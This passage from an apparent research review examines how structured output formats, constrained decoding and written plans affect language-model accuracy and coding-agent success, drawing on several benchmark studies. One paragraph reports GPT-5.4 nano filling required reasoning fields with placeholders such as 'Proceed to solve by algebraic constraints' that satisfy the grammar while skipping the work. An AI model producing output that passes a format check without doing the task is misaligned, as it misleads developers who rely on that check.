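Lee and colleagues found that constrained decoding lowers scores by 1.6 points, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it leaves scores unchanged or raises them. Their scoring rules could explain the difference, since Lee and colleagues are lenient with malformed output and Nguyen and colleagues are strict. Constrained decoding prevents malformed output, so it can raise scores a lot under the strict rule but hardly at all under the lenient one.

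Nguyen and colleagues report what share of each model's unconstrained JSON outputs parsed on GSM8K. Dividing the model's unconstrained score by that share gives its accuracy on the outputs that parsed. As a rough check, this accuracy should be close to the score with blocking if blocking mainly repairs syntax.

| Model | Outputs that parsed without blocking | Score without blocking | Accuracy on parsed outputs (calculated) | Score with blocking |
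| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 82.2% | 61.0% | 74.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98.6% | 88.8% | 90.1% | 90.6% |

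The last two columns differ by less than two points for seven of the eight models. The exception is Qwen3.5-2B, which still left 12% of its outputs unparsable with blocking on. Llama 3 8B, which appears to gain 30 points from blocking, was already right on 72% of its parsable outputs without it. The table omits Gemma 2 9B, whose score rose from 0% to 86.7%, because almost none of its unconstrained outputs parsed. The check is imperfect because the questions that yield valid JSON may be easier than the rest.

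Results on the harder version of Last Letter support the same interpretation. Qwen3-8B produced valid JSON every time, and adding the format constraint did not change its score of 34.4%. Qwen3.5-9B produced valid JSON only 60% of the time, and the same constraint raised its score from 41.3% to 60.9%.

Counting malformed outputs as wrong can also make a small loss in accuracy look like a large gain. In Lee and colleagues' tests of the open models, blocking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy under their lenient scoring fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If they had counted every malformed output as wrong, and if correct answers were equally common in valid and malformed outputs, accuracy would have risen by 19 points, from about 32% without blocking to 51% with it.

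Scoring therefore explains most of the disagreement, including the change of sign, but 1.6 points remain under lenient scoring. Those points may come from the grammars, which restrict the reasoning as well as the answer. Lee and colleagues' XML grammar forbids angle brackets anywhere in the reasoning field, so a model cannot write an inequality with the usual symbols. On MATH-500, five of the six open models scored 4 to 8 points lower in XML with blocking than without it. Valid JSON also restricts how a string can contain line breaks and backslashes, which are both common in mathematical writing. The theorem that blocking cannot lower accuracy does not apply when the constraint covers the reasoning.

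Lee and colleagues drew tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, while Nguyen and colleagues always took the most probable token, except on one competition benchmark. If the most probable token always fits the format, taking it produces the same text with or without blocking, which would explain the ties in Nguyen and colleagues' results.

Strict scoring is realistic for a developer whose software crashes on malformed JSON, and constrained decoding is clearly worthwhile in that case. Lenient scoring is a fairer test of whether the model reasoned less well, and by that measure constrained decoding has little effect either way. Both groups agree that asking for structured reasoning is the more important source of loss.

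### Reasoning first and formatting second

If models do worse because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Lee and colleagues tried two ways to separate them. In the first, the model answered in free text with no mention of a format, and a second call to the same model converted the answer to the required format. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, benchmark and format, and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

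That gain exceeds the average loss from the format, so the second call probably does more than recover that loss. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher after conversion than in its original free text. It may have chosen a letter in the second call when the first answer was unfinished or unclear. Conversion requires a second call and roughly twice as many tokens.

The other approach was to turn on thinking, so that the model reasoned in a separate passage before answering in the required format. Accuracy improved in 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, but worsened in 11. Thinking would have produced much of this improvement even without the required format. The format tax nearly disappeared in a fairer comparison, which allowed thinking both with and without the format. The format lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on each reasoning benchmark by 6 to 7 points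 without thinking and by at most 1 point with it.

Eight of the eleven cases that worsened were logic puzzles. Thinking can lower scores on these puzzles even when no format is required. Olmo 3 7B's free-form score fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with thinking on. Thinking also did not recover the losses in writing, whereas the two-call method recovered most of them for several models. Thinking lets the model work out an answer in a separate passage, but the model still has to compose its prose inside the markup.

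*Thinking Before Constraining* introduced In-Writing, a method that combines both stages in a single call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and from then on the software permits only tokens that fit the schema. When an opening brace could act as the trigger, the software sometimes cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30%. The token that normally ends the model's response is a better trigger, because the model then finishes its reasoning before it has to fill in the schema.

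With this trigger, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 66.2% when a simple text search extracted the answer from its free response. On Last Letter, Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 9.3% to 58.4%. The free reasoning was identical in both conditions, so these gains reflect more reliable answer extraction, not better reasoning. The formatting step added only 5 to 20 tokens. Reddy and colleagues likewise place a free draft before constrained output.

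Nguyen and colleagues' October experiments are a cleaner test of where the reasoning should go, because constrained decoding guaranteed the format of the final answer either way. With blocking on, they compared models that reasoned inside a JSON field with models that used In-Writing. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% with its reasoning inside the JSON and 75.8% with it outside. The gap was only two points for Qwen3.5-9B, and Gemma 2 9B scored the same both ways.

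Some small models had far larger gaps on Last Letter. Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned outside it, and SmolLM3-3B scored 0.2% and 63.4%. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in this comparison, scored 93.3% and 95.7%. Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside the JSON, but free reasoning was the safer choice for nearly every model.

A developer who follows this advice still gets a structured plan, but the plan summarizes earlier reasoning, and benchmark accuracy does not measure whether that summary is complete.

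### Which models lose accuracy

Newer closed models seem to show little or no format tax. In Lee and colleagues' tests without blocking, GPT-5 nano lost an average of 5.2 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast each gained 2.5. The last two gained mostly on the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that those models solved only in a structured format and found that the free-form failures were mostly real reasoning errors. The template appeared to help the models keep track of the constraints.

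Structure can also help when a model's usual approach is poor, as it did for some open models on the puzzles. About 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's free-form responses were guesses with no reasoning, which a required reasoning field prevented. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form answers with a table and fill it in before working through the clues. A JSON reasoning field made it work in order.

With blocking on, GPT-5.4 nano's results in JSON stayed near the free-form level, but its MATH-500 score fell by 59 points in XML and 29 in LaTeX. The model had stopped doing the calculations and filled the fields with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." These placeholders could satisfy the grammar, so a check on format alone would have missed the problem. With the same XML prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and the newer model 29.5%. Lee and colleagues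 think that OpenAI trained the newer model on JSON schemas and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

Training may explain other differences between models. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Across eleven models, the base models often did better with constrained decoding. The instruction-tuned models frequently lost accuracy on tasks that required them to generate text, but not on classification. Token probabilities suggest this happened because the constraint pushed the tuned models away from their usual conversational style and into wording to which they assigned lower probability. Worked examples helped constrained models more than unconstrained ones, which fits Kurt's complaint about bare prompts but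 fits less well with Lee and colleagues' finding that most of the performance loss remained even with examples.

For GPT-4o, a larger closed model from 2024, the format may have had little effect of its own. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on eight reasoning tasks. With structured output, scores rose in some cases, fell in others and sometimes stayed the same. A statistical analysis designed to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the instructions also affected the results. The analysis assumes that only certain causal relationships are possible, and it could have missed small effects. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was less sensitive to format than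 GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

That agrees with the results for thinking, and with Fan's conclusion that the same structured prompt can leave a strong model unaffected and badly harm a weak one. But capability is hard to separate from training. Without blocking, Olmo 3.1 32B lost less than one point on average, while Qwen3-32B, which is the same size, lost almost six.

None of these accuracy studies tested a model that was at the frontier in late 2026. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the newest closed ones were small, inexpensive versions. The trend suggests that the largest current models would lose little accuracy on short problems with two-field schemas, especially when they think first. The trend is weaker evidence about long plans with many nested fields, which none of the main comparisons included.

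## Experiments that add, remove or change a required plan

The benchmark tests compared reasoning inside a format with free reasoning. Other experiments add a plan where there was none or change the steps of an existing one. The smallest such change adds one field to a schema.

### A reasoning field before a label

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories: conclusion first, reason first, conclusion only, and reason only. The category labels were invented words such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model could not guess a category from its name. The schema contained the definitions. One version asked only for the label, and another required a free-text reasoning field before it.

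| Model | Thinking | Label only | Reasoning field, then label | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 53.8% | 77.5% | 23.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | off | 77.1% | 97.9% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 80.0% | 100.0% | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7% | 99.2% | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.9% | 97.5% | 14.6 |

The other five configurations had almost no room to improve, because they all scored between 98% and 100% with the label alone. These were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each with and without thinking, and GPT-5.4 with thinking.

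These gains are consistent with the format tax, because they are measured against a schema that left no room for written reasoning. For GPT-5.4, turning on thinking worked as well as adding the field. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking alone left the score about the same, and adding the field then raised it by 17.5 points. Lin suggests that the field makes the model work through the definitions in the schema. Alternatively, the model may have done very little thinking about such short messages.

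A gain of 20 points is about ten of the 48 messages. Lin ran every condition five times on the same messages, so the repeats show that the scores are stable, but not that other messages would give similar gains.

The experiment also showed that text in a schema can act as an instruction. Lin put correct label definitions in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, but paired them with the wrong labels in the schema. GPT-5.5's accuracy without thinking fell from 100% to 73%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 53% to 7%. A developer who describes a plan in both places should therefore make sure the two descriptions agree.

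### Scoring how closely an agent follows a plan

Labelling a message takes one response, whereas an agent repairing software takes many steps and can drift away from its plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied this drift in 16,991 trajectories from SWE-agent, an open-source harness for software repair. Its system prompt contains a plan with four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
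2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run the reproduction test again and write further tests of the repair.

This instructed plan is advisory, since SWE-agent does not enforce it.

Nearly all the trajectories came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, or reported problems, from software projects. The agents used four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a small model specialized in coding. Each model worked through the issues under eight settings:

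- the standard plan
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
- the standard plan with the project's existing tests run at the start and end
- the standard plan with a summary of the changes at the end
- the standard plan with the patch before reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

Software turned each trajectory into a sequence of phases and scored it in three ways. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and *D* the set of phases the agent carried out, including any that are not in the plan. Vertical bars mean the number of phases in a set.

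- The phase score is |Φ ∩ *D*| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- The order score is *L* / |Φ|, where *L* is the largest number of planned phases that first appear in the planned order.
- The fidelity score is |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *D*|, which falls when the agent adds phases from outside the plan.

Liu and colleagues call the combined score plan compliance. It is the cube root of the product of the three scores, and a run that matches the plan perfectly scores 1.

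Suppose an agent writes a reproduction test before looking through the code, then navigates, patches and validates. It has carried out all four planned phases and added no others, so its phase and fidelity scores are 1. Only three phases (reproduction, patch and validation) first appear in the planned order, so the order score is 3/4. The combined score is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 1, or about 0.91.

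Another agent reads the code, edits it and submits the result, skipping reproduction and validation. Its phase score and order score are both 2/4, and its fidelity score is 1. Its combined score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers the combined score more than misplacing one because it reduces both the phase score and the order score.

| Run | Phase | Order | Fidelity | Combined |
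| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four phases, with reproduction first | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigation and patch only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four phases in order, plus the existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Running a project's existing tests is good practice, but it lowers an agent's score almost as much as doing a phase out of order. The scores also don't measure quality, so a reproduction test that checks the wrong thing gets full credit. An agent can return to an earlier phase without penalty, because the order score counts only the first time each phase appears.

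### How closely the models followed the standard plan

The table gives the share of issues each model resolved under the standard plan and its average compliance on resolved and on unresolved issues.

| Model | Issues resolved | Compliance when resolved | Compliance when unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
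| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Devstral-small nearly always completed the four phases in order and lost points mainly for also running existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped a phase or did one early. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder issues. On easier ones it tended to skip reproduction, probably because the description gave enough information to find the bug.

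Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helps agents resolve issues. But compliance differs only slightly between resolved and unresolved issues, and the difference is statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. It could also arise even if the plan didn't help, because simple issues are easier both to resolve and to work through in order. Changing the plan while keeping the issues the same is a better test.

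### Removing, adding and moving phases

When the plan was removed, the system prompt asked only for changes that would satisfy the issue description, and all four models resolved fewer issues. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and substantial for the two DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1.

Removing a single phase could lower performance more than removing the whole plan. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini resolved notably fewer issues. Both still wrote reproduction tests in many runs, but less consistently than with no plan. The models probably treated the three-phase plan as complete and so sometimes skipped a step they would otherwise have taken.

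Leaving the validation phase out of the plan badly hurt GPT-5 mini's performance, because the model relies on that phase to find and correct faulty patches. Devstral-small's performance dropped less than it had when the reproduction phase was left out. The drop was only slight for DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation when it has no plan.

When the plan omitted the reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text on 349 of the 500 issues. SWE-agent could not run them, and the runs ended in errors. The same failures occurred when Liu and colleagues removed validation or added existing tests. It is unclear why a small edit to the plan would disrupt the format of tool calls, but the resulting low scores are weak evidence about planning. The claim that an incomplete plan is worse than none therefore rests mainly on results from the other models.

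Adding phases to the plan, even sensible ones, did not help either. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran existing tests unprompted, and adding this step to the plan barely changed their success. DeepSeek-V3's success fell more. Running the existing tests first fills the context with long output, and Liu and colleagues think this led the model to set up the test environment instead of looking for the bug. Adding a summary at the end, which does not interfere with the repair, made little difference to most models.

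Putting the patch before reproduction tested whether agents would follow an order that conflicted with their habits. Devstral-small's average order score on resolved issues was 0.75, the same score an agent would get by completing every phase in the old order. Its success still fell moderately, as did GPT-5 mini's. DeepSeek-V3's success rate hardly changed, from 38.3% to 38% on the issues where its results were stable, although it uses reproduction less and might have been expected to benefit from having that phase later.

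Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the only change that improved success for all four models. As a trajectory grows, the original plan becomes a smaller part of the context, which fills with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning. The reminders raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the others, so higher compliance cannot explain the whole benefit. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer detours, such as exploring unrelated directories. The standard plan is general enough to suit almost any repair. Reminders of a more detailed plan might be less useful, since they could discourage an agent from revising steps that turn out to be wrong.

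### Why a plan can help a model that only partly follows it

Habits from training shape what these agents do. With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still went through the four standard phases in most runs, and GPT-5 mini often went through all of them except reproduction. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest average compliance with the standard plan, lost the most when the plan was removed.

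These findings are compatible because a model that only partly follows a plan can still do more than it would without one. Without a plan, both DeepSeek models mostly did only navigation and patching, two of the four phases. With the plan, DeepSeek-R1's phase score was about 0.7, or nearly three of the four phases. The plan therefore added most of a phase to the average run, even though the model complied poorly. Devstral-small depended less on the plan because it largely repeated what the model already did.

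Liu and colleagues also argue that a plan can guide the agent's reasoning at each step even when the agent does not carry out every phase, and that without one the DeepSeek models settle on a patch too early. Both models' runs were indeed simpler without a plan. DeepSeek-V3 is a better example than DeepSeek-R1, whose trouble with tool calls may have contributed to its losses.

Most of Devstral-small's high compliance score therefore reflects habits it would have had anyway, while DeepSeek-R1's lower score conceals a large effect.

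The standard plan also seems to have prevented some repairs, since every model resolved a few issues only when it had no plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch in failed attempts to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and produced a correct patch. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered the fix from its training data, in which case the plan interrupted recall rather than better reasoning.

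### Random variation and harder issues

An agent can resolve an issue on one attempt and fail on the next with the same plan. To measure this variation, Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found statistically significant differences between the runs. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times on 401 of the 500 issues, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. The researchers then compared the other plans on only these issues, and the main findings held.

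This filter reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. Suppose a model resolves an issue 80% of the time. It will succeed three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the issue will then count as stable. A further run would still fail 20% of the time, even if the new plan made no difference.

The results show a sign of this leftover noise. With validation removed from the plan, Devstral-small resolved 19 stable issues that it had never resolved under the standard plan. The agents had validated their patches anyway in the newly resolved cases, so Liu and colleagues attributed these successes partly to chance. With the whole plan removed, Devstral-small resolved 16 such issues, and GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3 also resolved no more of them than when only validation was removed. Much of the apparent harm from the standard plan could therefore be chance, although the pattern of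 bad reproduction tests suggests that some of it is real.

Models may have seen the repairs for public issues during training, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to overlap less with training data. The models resolved so few of its 266 Python issues that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had resolved under the standard plan.

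Compliance was 13% lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified. The agents gave up on reproduction tests early and checked patches with existing tests. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching, often without reaching validation. This could mean that agents follow plans less closely when a task is unfamiliar, or that hard tasks leave less opportunity to finish a plan. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It is also a poor basis for comparing success under different plans, since it used only 31 issues, all selected because the standard plan had worked on them at least once.

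SWE-agent's developers wrote the standard plan, and the researchers wrote the variations. No agent wrote its own plan for a particular issue. Such a plan can specify the suspect file and the intended change, so an agent may follow it more or less closely than it would a general list of phases.

### Developers' tests of planning prompts

Companies that sell models have run similar tests on their own systems. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, a "think" tool for writing down its reasoning between actions. The tool works like a ReAct thought, and the model can choose whether to use it.

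The main test was τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers while following a company's policies. On the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 37.0% without the tool to 57.0% with the tool plus a prompt containing examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool alone helped less, about as much as extended thinking, in which Claude reasons separately before responding. On the retail tasks, which have simpler policies, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%.

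The large airline gain came when the model had both a place to think and advice on what to think about. Anthropic did not test the advice without the tool, so the advice alone might have produced much of the gain. A similar tool improved results on SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, by an average of 1.6%. Anthropic found no improvement on tasks that needed only one tool call, several independent calls, or simple instruction-following.

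Because extended thinking has improved since the test, a later note on the same page recommends it over the tool in most cases. Anthropic's advice for Claude 4 likewise suggested prompting the model to reflect on the results of each tool call and use its thinking to plan the next action. More recently, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* argues that loading prompts with task-specific instructions in advance does not scale across many tasks.

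OpenAI's advice has changed more sharply. The Decoder reported that the company's GPT-5.1 guide included a prompt ordering the model to plan extensively before each function call and reflect on the result afterward. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* instead advises developers to describe the desired outcome and remove detailed step-by-step guidance unless the product requires a particular path. According to this guide, older prompts often specified too much of the process because earlier models needed help staying on track, but the same instructions can narrow GPT-5.5's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical.

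OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal coding-agent runs, shorter system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%. OpenAI recommends removing repeated instructions and unnecessary examples, and simplifying tool descriptions. The figures do not isolate planning instructions, so they cannot show how much a plan helped or hurt.

The advice is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which performed almost as well without a plan because they already followed most of it by default. If training has improved newer models' default behavior, a general plan should help them even less. But in the same experiment, removing one phase could hurt performance more than removing the whole plan, so shortening a prompt is not always harmless. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and repeating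 the same tests after each change.

Old plans may also remain in places that developers overlook, such as `AGENTS.md` files, which hold standing guidance for a coding agent. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in such files. Unclear or conflicting guidance there may make the model stop work early, and OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files.

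The newest guides treat stopping at a plan as a problem to correct. The GPT-6 guide has a prompt telling the model not to stop after proposing a plan when the user has asked for action. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has a similar prompt telling the model to carry out the work itself, if authorized, when it is about to end its turn with a plan or a suggested next step. Neither guide's recommended prompts include a general instruction to plan before acting.

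OpenAI still encourages explicit plans for difficult work. Its guidance for the coding agent Codex recommends a Plan mode, in which the agent gathers context and asks questions before changing the code. For longer tasks, it suggests a template called `PLANS.md`. The GPT-5.5 guide also lists what an implementation plan should contain, including the files involved, the checks to run and what to do if something fails. In these cases the developer supplies only the plan's form, and the agent fills in the steps for the task.

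## Comparisons of declared plans with the actions that follow

When an agent writes its own plan, the plan is a forecast that can be checked against the agent's recorded actions. Developers supplied the plans in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but Oota and colleagues had agents write their own and compared them with what the agents then did. They used the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B.

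The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a simulated home described in text, such as heating a tomato and putting it in the garbage can. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204 tasks) involve websites. Oota and colleagues also used all 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified.

The agents worked with no plan, with an advisory plan, or with a plan enforced by a program built for its type. The model could choose among four types:

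- A fixed plan is a complete list of steps that the agent may not change.
- A sequential plan proceeds one step at a time, and the agent may revise the remaining steps after each result.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and smaller steps, which a coordinating model hands out to workers.
- A search plan consists of up to four rival plans. The program carries out each one from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best run.

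### How often agents kept their own plans

A rule-based program scored the advisory plans by trying to match each declared step to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as kept only if it could match every checkable step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the plan, overall and by number of declared steps.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
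| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
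| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The paper's abstract puts the share at 22–45% across three benchmarks. That range leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench and the higher figures for WebArena. (The paper's text gives 65.6–69.1% for WebArena, which conflicts with its own table.)

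Agents kept to longer plans less often in almost every case, partly because a plan counted as kept only if the agent completed every step in order. An agent that completes each step in order 85% of the time will keep a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20%. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web fall at roughly this rate, so it may have carried out most of the steps in many of the plans it broke. Gemma's drop on ALFWorld, from 50% at four or five steps to 5% at six or seven, is much too steep to be explained by a constant risk of failure at each step.

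The scoring program may have counted some permitted revisions as failures. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 tasks in every set of runs. A sequential plan allows the agent to change later steps, but the program still compared the run with the original list. This problem does not affect the scores for fixed plans, which allow no revision. DeepSeek kept only 29% of those on Mind2Web and 30% on SWE-bench.

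Agents rarely followed hierarchical plans, but those plans were also longer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of length. On ALFWorld, Gemma followed 49.4% of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps, and 0.8% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged 10 steps.

### How reliably anyone can judge a kept plan

Oota and colleagues had two people read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and decide whether each had kept its plan. The two gave the same verdict on 71. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

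κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*),

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.35, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%. Perfect agreement would give 1. The rule-based program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.31 and 0.34.

One example from the study shows why it is hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. The plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then do the same with a second pillow. The agent picked up the first pillow and tried to pick up the second before returning to the sofa. It went back for the second later. A strict reader might count the early attempt as a departure from the plan, while a lenient one would see every step completed in order.

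Classifying a single action is much easier. When Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 actions by phase, their labels and the software's agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). These were the first actions in each phase and may have been unusually clear. Even so, the gap suggests that readers can tell what an agent did at one moment but disagree about whether a series of actions fulfils a plan.

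Random errors in the verdicts would obscure the differences between short and long plans, while missed matches could exaggerate them. If the program missed 5% of the steps that agents completed, a perfectly executed three-step plan would pass 86% of the time and a ten-step plan only 60%. The decline with length is probably real, since it is far larger on most benchmarks than in this example, but its exact size is uncertain. The human check also covered only ALFWorld.

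### What enforcement adds to success

For runs with enforced plans, Oota and colleagues measured how often the agent completed the task. They did not score these runs for structure, because enforced plans keep their order by design. The table gives success rates in percent. For the enforced plans, the software applied one type of plan to every task, regardless of which type the model would have chosen.

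| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Advisory plan | Enforced: fixed | Enforced: sequential | Enforced: hierarchical | Enforced: search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
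| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

In the headline result, DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48.0% with an advisory plan to 91.8% with enforced search plans, which ran an average of 3.3 candidates per task. Enforcing only one plan per task raised success to 55.6% with fixed plans, 63.3% with sequential plans and 84.0% with hierarchical plans.

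Search was also the best of the four types in hindsight. DeepSeek's success rate was 72.1% when it chose the type for each task, but would have been 74.5% if the same choices had been shuffled among the tasks. Across all the benchmarks, no model's choices were reliably better than shuffled ones.

Extra attempts explain part of search's lead. Oota and colleagues ran DeepSeek three times on each ALFWorld task without a plan and let the judge pick one run, which raised success from 44.0% to 52.6%. A perfect judge would have raised it to 60.0%, still far below the rate with search. Rival plans may help because they send the agent to different places. In one run, the first plan had the agent look for a tomato in the fridge, and the second had it look on the countertop.

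In other cases, repeated runs explained more of the improvement. If a perfect judge had picked the best of three runs without a plan, Qwen would have scored 75.8% on ALFWorld, close to the 79.6% it reached with search. On SWE-bench, both models tested did slightly better with three such runs and the ordinary judge than with search.

DeepSeek's results on SWE-bench offer little support for enforcing a fixed plan, since its success rate was 37.2% with one and 38.4% with no plan. The reported gain from 36.0% to 44.2% is the hierarchical plan's improvement over an advisory plan, which did slightly worse than no plan. Qwen and Gemma each scored 12 points higher with a fixed enforced plan than with no plan. On WebArena, however, the same kind of plan lowered DeepSeek's score by 8 points. Mind2Web was so hard that no method completed more than 15% of the tasks.

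Gemma's largest gain was on ALFWorld, where a fixed enforced plan raised its success from 11.2% to 51.5%. The low starting point suggests that Gemma had trouble with the generic loop, so the new program may have helped for reasons other than keeping steps in order.

Agents also may not finish a plan even when it is enforced. The benchmark environments limited them to 24 actions per task. On ALFWorld, agents with fixed enforced plans completed 86–93% of their steps. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek completed 30% of the steps in its fixed plans and 16% in its hierarchical plans, while Qwen completed 31% and 27%. Sequential plans scored 100% on SWE-bench, probably because a revised run is scored against its latest plan.

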